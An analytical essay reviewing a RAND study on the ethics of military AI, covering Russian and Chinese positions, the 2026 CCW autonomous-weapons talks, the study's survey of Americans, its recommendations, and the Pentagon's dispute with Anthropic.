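Russia's delegation opposed a ban in 2018, arguing mainly that nobody had adequately defined autonomous weapons and that existing law already regulated them. The first argument has some merit. Since 1978, Soviet and then Russian engineers have built devices that protect armoured vehicles by detecting and stopping incoming anti-tank missiles. These devices must act without human approval because no crew could react in time. A badly drafted ban might prohibit them along with the weapons that worry campaigners.

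For the second reason, Russia relied on the legal reviews required by Article 36, and urged the United States to join the protocol that contains it. But no international body checks these reviews, and states have no common standard for conducting them. Russia accepted a "due level of human control" but insisted that each state choose the form. It also suggested that algorithms written by humans provide enough control, which would mean that a missile picking its own targets for a month was under human control because a programmer had written its code.

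The specialists whom Morgan and colleagues interviewed thought that Russia cared far more about catching up with the United States than about ethics. Robots could also relieve a shortage of soldiers and save money on training and pensions. The team predicted that Russia would drop any reservations about autonomy if it felt its existence was threatened. The prediction is plausible, but it is based largely on a few interviews and on Russia's general suspicion of NATO.

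Russia's ambitions in 2018 were well ahead of its technology. A government committee had set a target of making 30 percent of military equipment robotic by 2025, but the Uran-9, an unmanned tank, had reportedly performed poorly in Syria. The date has passed, but the target as the RAND team reports it doesn't define "robotic" or "equipment", so it is a poor measure of progress. Russia may have met it if every small drone it has flown over Ukraine counts as one item, but almost certainly has not if the measure is the share of tanks, aircraft and ships that operate without a crew.

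### RYAN and the 40 percent threshold

Russia was interested in having computers make judgments long before it had robots. In the early 1980s, the Soviet security service, the KGB, built a computer model called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Analysts continually entered intelligence into the model, which calculated Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. If the figure fell below 40 percent, the KGB and military leaders would advise the Kremlin to strike first with nuclear weapons.

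RYAN could not launch anything. People collected the data and would have made the decision. The danger was that a single number would make a guess about American intentions look like a measurement. The threshold was also based on the assumption that weakness was a reason to attack, which better data could not have corrected. Leaders who saw the figure approaching 40 might have felt they were running out of time, even if the United States had no plan to attack.

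Morgan and colleagues go further and say the Soviet leadership almost started a nuclear war by obsessing over the model. Their own account doesn't support this, since it never reports the figure falling below the threshold. They have a stronger example in the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would be much larger and did not pass the alarm on. The team suggests such incidents may have left Russian officers with a healthy distrust of automation. That may be true, but one interviewee said that Russia still "wants to make war a math problem", and the military has continued to develop mathematical models that forecast the course of operations.

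### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Unlike missile silos, which inspectors can count, a weapon's autonomy is not visible from outside, as the Aegis settings show. Other weapons might need only a software update to attack without human approval. Even a government that opened its weapons to inspection could change the settings after the inspectors left.

This is a strong objection to relying on a ban for security, but some bans can still be useful. Neither the CCW protocol on blinding lasers nor the Biological Weapons Convention has an inspection system, yet the RAND team saw Chinese behaviour improve under both. A treaty can influence what governments buy, how they train their forces and how much political damage they expect if someone exposes a violation.

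Autonomous weapons are harder to limit than blinding lasers in one respect, because a country could keep a person in the loop throughout peacetime and remove that person on the first day of a war, whereas a country that has stopped making blinding lasers needs time to build new ones. Its rivals know this and have a reason to prepare the same option. A treaty might therefore do more to restrain the use of autonomous weapons against people in ordinary operations than to reassure major powers about a war with each other.

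### The 2026 treaty talks

Morgan and colleagues correctly predicted that states would not agree to a ban or other regulation in the near term. The CCW's 2021 review conference ended without progress after the United States, Japan and others blocked moves towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). The CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors can stop a proposal that most members support.

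Support for a treaty grew anyway. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging CCW members to complete a draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). That September, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, the number had risen to more than 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report set out elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations transcript, so it left open whether the rules would be binding.

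The November review conference was supposed to take the next step, but it began with Russia holding up proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

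Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how that proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and postponed deciding its legal force.

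Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames the United States and Russia. He describes specific objections in the final hours only from Russia, but says the United States had also weakened the text earlier in the week and in September. He does not mention China. The result suits all three governments because each can take part in the talks and still veto any rule it dislikes.

### Whether Washington had little to lose

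Morgan and colleagues recommended a more active American approach. They argued that the United States had little to lose by negotiating on China's proposal, because American policy was already stricter than the proposed ban. An agreement would place at least some obligations on China, and might push it to adopt legal reviews like those American weapons undergo.

The RAND team was right that the United States had little to lose from China's proposed ban in 2018. The ban would not have affected any existing or planned American weapon, and the consensus rule would have let the United States reject a wider one. The benefit to the United States is more doubtful. The team expected China to moderate its behaviour under a treaty requiring some level of human control, but China's text required no human control over a weapon that lacked even one of the five features, so the United States would have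 needed a stronger text to gain much.

The team suggested improving the definition by removing the requirement that a weapon learn and expand its own abilities. They called this narrowing the definition, but removing a condition would bring more weapons into the ban. The ban still would not have covered the loitering munition in the table, because that weapon attacks only a certain kind of target. A useful agreement would also have had to drop the requirement of indiscriminate effect, and both countries would then have had to consider weapons they might want to use.

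That choice would require the United States to give up more now that it is planning a command for autonomous warfare. It still gives up very little by joining the talks, because it keeps its veto. But a treaty that changed how China or Russia fights would almost certainly have to limit American weapons too.

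## The survey of Americans, the report's recommendations and their reception

### The survey

Morgan and colleagues had a legal as well as a political reason to survey Americans about military AI. The Martens Clause, a principle first written into the 1899 Hague Convention, leaves people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a situation. Some critics argue that the clause already prohibits autonomous weapons because the public opposes them. A survey can at least test whether the public does oppose them.

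Earlier American surveys had asked only general questions. In 2013, for example, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent of 1,000 respondents opposed the trend towards completely autonomous weapons. The RAND team wanted reactions to particular uses, so it shortened the vignettes from its expert interviews to single sentences. Respondents rated 26 statements from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5) and answered nine questions about themselves. The team recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each $0.71 for about ten minutes' work.

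The study's summary lists about 2,500 respondents, but its appendix lists 2,047. The team then removed the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth, along with people who skipped most questions or gave the same answer throughout, which left 1,586.

| Statement, shortened | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The US military may use missiles that find and destroy targets *without* human authorisation | 17 | almost 70 |
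| It may use such missiles *only with* human authorisation | about 70 | about 17 |
| It may use autonomous drones to attack enemy combatants | 45 | 33 |
| It may use autonomous weapons when an enemy *without* them is winning a battle | 40 | 36 |
| It may use autonomous weapons when an enemy *with* them is winning a battle | 67 | 13 |
| It may use a computer program to locate enemy targets | 87 | 6 |
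| It may continue to invest in military AI | 63 | 16 |
| The United States should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53 | 22 |

The survey's respondents objected most to making fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations. More than 76 percent opposed this, slightly more than the 72 percent who objected to unauthorised missile attacks near civilians.

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both the statement on a ban and the one on a winning enemy, since 53 and 67 percent add up to 120. Someone can hold both views without contradiction if they want every country to give up a weapon but don't want their own side to be the only one without it.

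The wording causes more trouble, because the survey never defined "autonomous" and the statement about drones did not mention authorisation. Support for that statement was 28 points higher than for missiles "without human authorization". Some of that gap may reflect the difference between drones and missiles, but many respondents probably assumed that a person would still be in charge of the drones. The 67 percent figure is uncertain for the same reason. Framing can also affect support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2015 American experiment in which support for autonomous weapons rose from 41 to 61 percent when the questions presented them as effective protection for US soldiers.

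The sample did not match the US population. Men made up 56 percent of it. White people made up 75 percent, compared with 61 percent nationally, and Hispanic people 6 percent, a third of their national share. Fifty-three percent of respondents had a four-year degree, compared with 30 percent of Americans. Democrats, who were warier of autonomy than Republicans, were 44 percent of the sample and 31 percent of the country. This political imbalance matters little, since weighting each party's average answer by its national share moves the score for missiles without authorisation only from 2.20 to about 2.24 on the five-point scale. Readers cannot make the same check for education or race because the appendix does not break down answers by either.

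The study is wrong, or at least unsupported, when it states in Chapter 7 that people with military experience felt more strongly that autonomous weapons should be banned. In the appendix, their average on that question was 3.55, compared with 3.53 for people who had neither served nor worked in government, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with military experience were also more willing than that group to accept missiles that attack without authorisation.

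The survey is good evidence that the human's role and the enemy's behaviour change people's answers, because the differences are large and the same people gave both answers. It is much weaker evidence of how many Americans hold each view. In a sample like this, 53 percent support for a ban does not establish a public conscience that could settle a legal question.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a similar ordering from a more recent poll. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 Americans, in January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. Fully autonomous lethal force scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield,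 and RAND's respondents had also been more accepting of defensive uses. Because the two polls used different scales and wording, comparing them cannot establish whether Americans have become more accepting.

Jungherr and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that such people may expect rivals to use it and fear falling behind, though their data cannot confirm this. That explanation would fit the answers in RAND's survey about an enemy with autonomous weapons.

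### The six recommendations

The study's last chapter says there are five recommendations but lists six. The first three are for the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the other three also involve the State Department.

1. Organise, train and equip forces for a world in which military AI is common, and teach officers when a human should be in, on or out of the loop.
2. Understand the ethical concerns of technologists, companies and the public, including through regular surveys.
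3. Tell the public what the military is doing to reduce the risks, so as to avoid a backlash against "killer robots".
4. Follow the CCW talks and track other countries' positions.
5. Cooperate with allies on technology and bring policies into line.
6. Explore confidence-building measures with China, Russia and others.

The third recommendation fits poorly with the rest of the study. It advises leaders to emphasise that they have concentrated on "high-reward and low-risk systems", such as data analytics. But the study warns about such software, which it calls "autonomy at rest", and says that respondents who approved of it may not have appreciated the danger. Leaders who followed the advice would have been reassuring people about a risk they may already have underestimated. That reassurance would have looked very poor after the strike on the school in Minab.

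### Matching the enemy

The study gives its most consequential advice after the list, in its closing pages, where it recommends that the United States keep developing military AI and design any lethal autonomous weapon to operate with a person in the loop. It says some systems should also be able to run with a person on or out of the loop when the tactical situation requires it. If an enemy starts using fully autonomous weapons, it adds, US forces "should be able to match this escalation", within the law of armed conflict.

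An exception like this need not destroy the rule. If two countries promise not to go first and both keep the promise, the exception never applies. Many states that accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas reserved the right to retaliate in kind, but the ban still had some force.

Soldiers can usually tell when they have been gassed, but an American commander may not be able to tell whether an enemy's drones are fully autonomous. Drones that react within a fraction of a second may be choosing their own targets, or an operator may have approved the targets beforehand. If the commander guesses wrong and switches to full autonomy, the enemy then faces a real autonomous attack and has a reason to do the same. The study does not specify who decides that an enemy has used full autonomy, what evidence they need, or when US forces should switch back. According to its survey chapter, a war between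 two forces with these weapons would carry "significant risks of escalation" because switching modes is so easy.

Morgan and colleagues rely partly on human override, writing that every system must have failsafe controls that let operators intervene promptly. But by the study's definitions, a weapon that someone can stop is *on* the loop, so a weapon with a working override is not fully autonomous. An override is also least likely to help when an enemy is jamming communications or attacking too fast for people to follow, which is when the military case for full autonomy is strongest. Limits set before launch, such as limits on area and time, would be a more dependable safeguard in those conditions.

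Their legal argument is stronger. An enemy's conduct does not make it lawful to attack civilians, so the exception covers only uses that were already lawful, such as attacks on warships on the open sea or on other drones. This rules out the worst cases, but it also means that keeping a person in the loop is partly a precaution beyond what the law clearly requires, and that the United States would drop this precaution in the middle of a hard-fought war, when mistakes are especially likely.

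The remaining argument is about the danger of falling behind. A force that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't, and the RAND team called it unacceptable to "cede the field". Such a loss is plausible in missile defence or a battle between drone swarms. But the team found no specific weakness that ethical limits had caused in any of the three countries, so the disadvantage was a forecast. Even if the forecast is right, jamming or better defences may be a better answer to an autonomous weapon than another autonomous weapon.

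The study also warns of a "race to the bottom", in which competition pushes states to field AI before it is safe and people gradually lose control of it. The exception is compatible with the concern about safety, because a military that builds and tests an autonomous mode years in advance has less need to rush one out during a war. But it conflicts with the concern about human control. Rivals will notice the preparations and make their own, and the American standard in wartime will then depend on whichever opponent is least careful. The study mentions the tension between preparing to win and avoiding an arms race, but leaves it to US leaders to manage.

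The study's summary recommends developing military AI where cost-benefit analysis is favourable, taking account of the measures and countermeasures that would follow. The final chapter omits this useful condition, which would require planners to ask whether the United States would still be better off after its rivals had responded.

The report also cites its survey as suggesting that the public "understands the need to match enemy escalation to avoid defeat". The statement that won 67 percent support described an enemy that was using autonomous weapons and winning. The researchers did not ask about matching an enemy that was losing, which the exception also allows. Respondents were much happier with autonomous drones that defend US soldiers against an enemy swarm. That statement averaged 4.1 out of 5, one of the highest scores in the survey. An exception limited to defence against other machines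 would have had firmer public support and put fewer lives at risk.

### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

The recommendation about technologists was a response to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *How should militaries use AI?* (2020), thousands of Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 demanding that the company leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". In June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract, which ran until March 2019. Maven continued and grew, and the data-analysis company Palantir was reportedly taking over by the end of 2019. Morgan and colleagues thought the episode showed a "deficit of trust" that the Pentagon had to repair.

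The deficit may have been narrower than it seemed. For a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, the military lawyer Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and Bowne identified its slow and rigid contracting rules as one of the main obstacles. Executives did not sign the Google letter, however, and they can want the work even when many of their engineers do not.

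In 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was willing to supply the military but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

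Courts have disagreed about the government's measures against Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal judge called them "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court upheld the supply-chain risk label with one judge dissenting, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

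Anthropic's second limit is close to the RAND team's default rule without its exception. The Pentagon's demand for every lawful use would keep that exception and, in principle, allow much more. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. But it could have acted on that argument by buying from another supplier. Punishing a supplier for asking for a human role in killing gives technologists reason to think the military does not take their concerns seriously.

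### Agreements with China

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps by which rivals reduce mistrust without a treaty. The RAND team suggested starting with shared safety standards and testing methods, or with keeping military AI away from terrorists. It assumed that no government wants weapons it cannot predict or control. Some Chinese and American thinkers share a related fear, that machines will speed up combat beyond human control. According to a report by the think tank CNAS (2021), the Chinese thinkers call this a battlefield "singularity" and the Americans call it "hyperwar".

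Progress has come mainly between the United States and China. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, a dialogue on AI to meet in November, and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

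*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI, without explaining how this would work. The agreement sounds like the RAND rule, but its scope depends heavily on what counts as "major". An air campaign presumably does, but it is less clear whether one missile does, or a program that adds a building to a target list.

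These agreements are worth having and go further than Morgan and colleagues could have counted on in 2018, but they differ from what the team proposed. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, and only if events move slowly enough for officials to talk. It might stop a crisis over a stray drone from growing, but would do little in a "flash war". Shared testing standards could make accidents less likely, but the two governments have not announced any. Russia is not a party to the September or November agreements.

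### How the study was received

The RAND study seems to have attracted no extended review and no detailed reply from campaigners for a ban, although they would have found plenty to dispute in its match-the-enemy exception. In autumn 2020, about six months after the study's release, an article in The Ploughshares Monitor, published by a Canadian peace organisation, covered Project Maven, human control and the danger of an arms race without mentioning the study.

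Other writers have cited the study in passing. Bowne, for instance, lists it in a footnote among several works on how AI might affect national security, and does not discuss its survey or recommendations there. Such citations don't show whether the study persuaded the writers who cited it.

The study's influence on official policy is hard to establish. Later American policy, including the Pentagon's 2020 principles on human judgement and the recent talks with China, resembles some of the report's advice. But many people were recommending similar things, and little public evidence connects those decisions to this study. The delay before publication can't have helped, since the Pentagon had already adopted its principles by March 2020.

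RAND has continued to study the subject. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, from its European branch, treats AI as a set of general-purpose technologies with civilian and military uses, and looks at both competition between states and combat. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025), a three-page article for a Royal Air Force publication, argues that defence leaders urgently need to understand the ethical dilemmas because AI may become "an actor in warfighting". Morgan and colleagues had given the US Air Force much the same warning seven years earlier.
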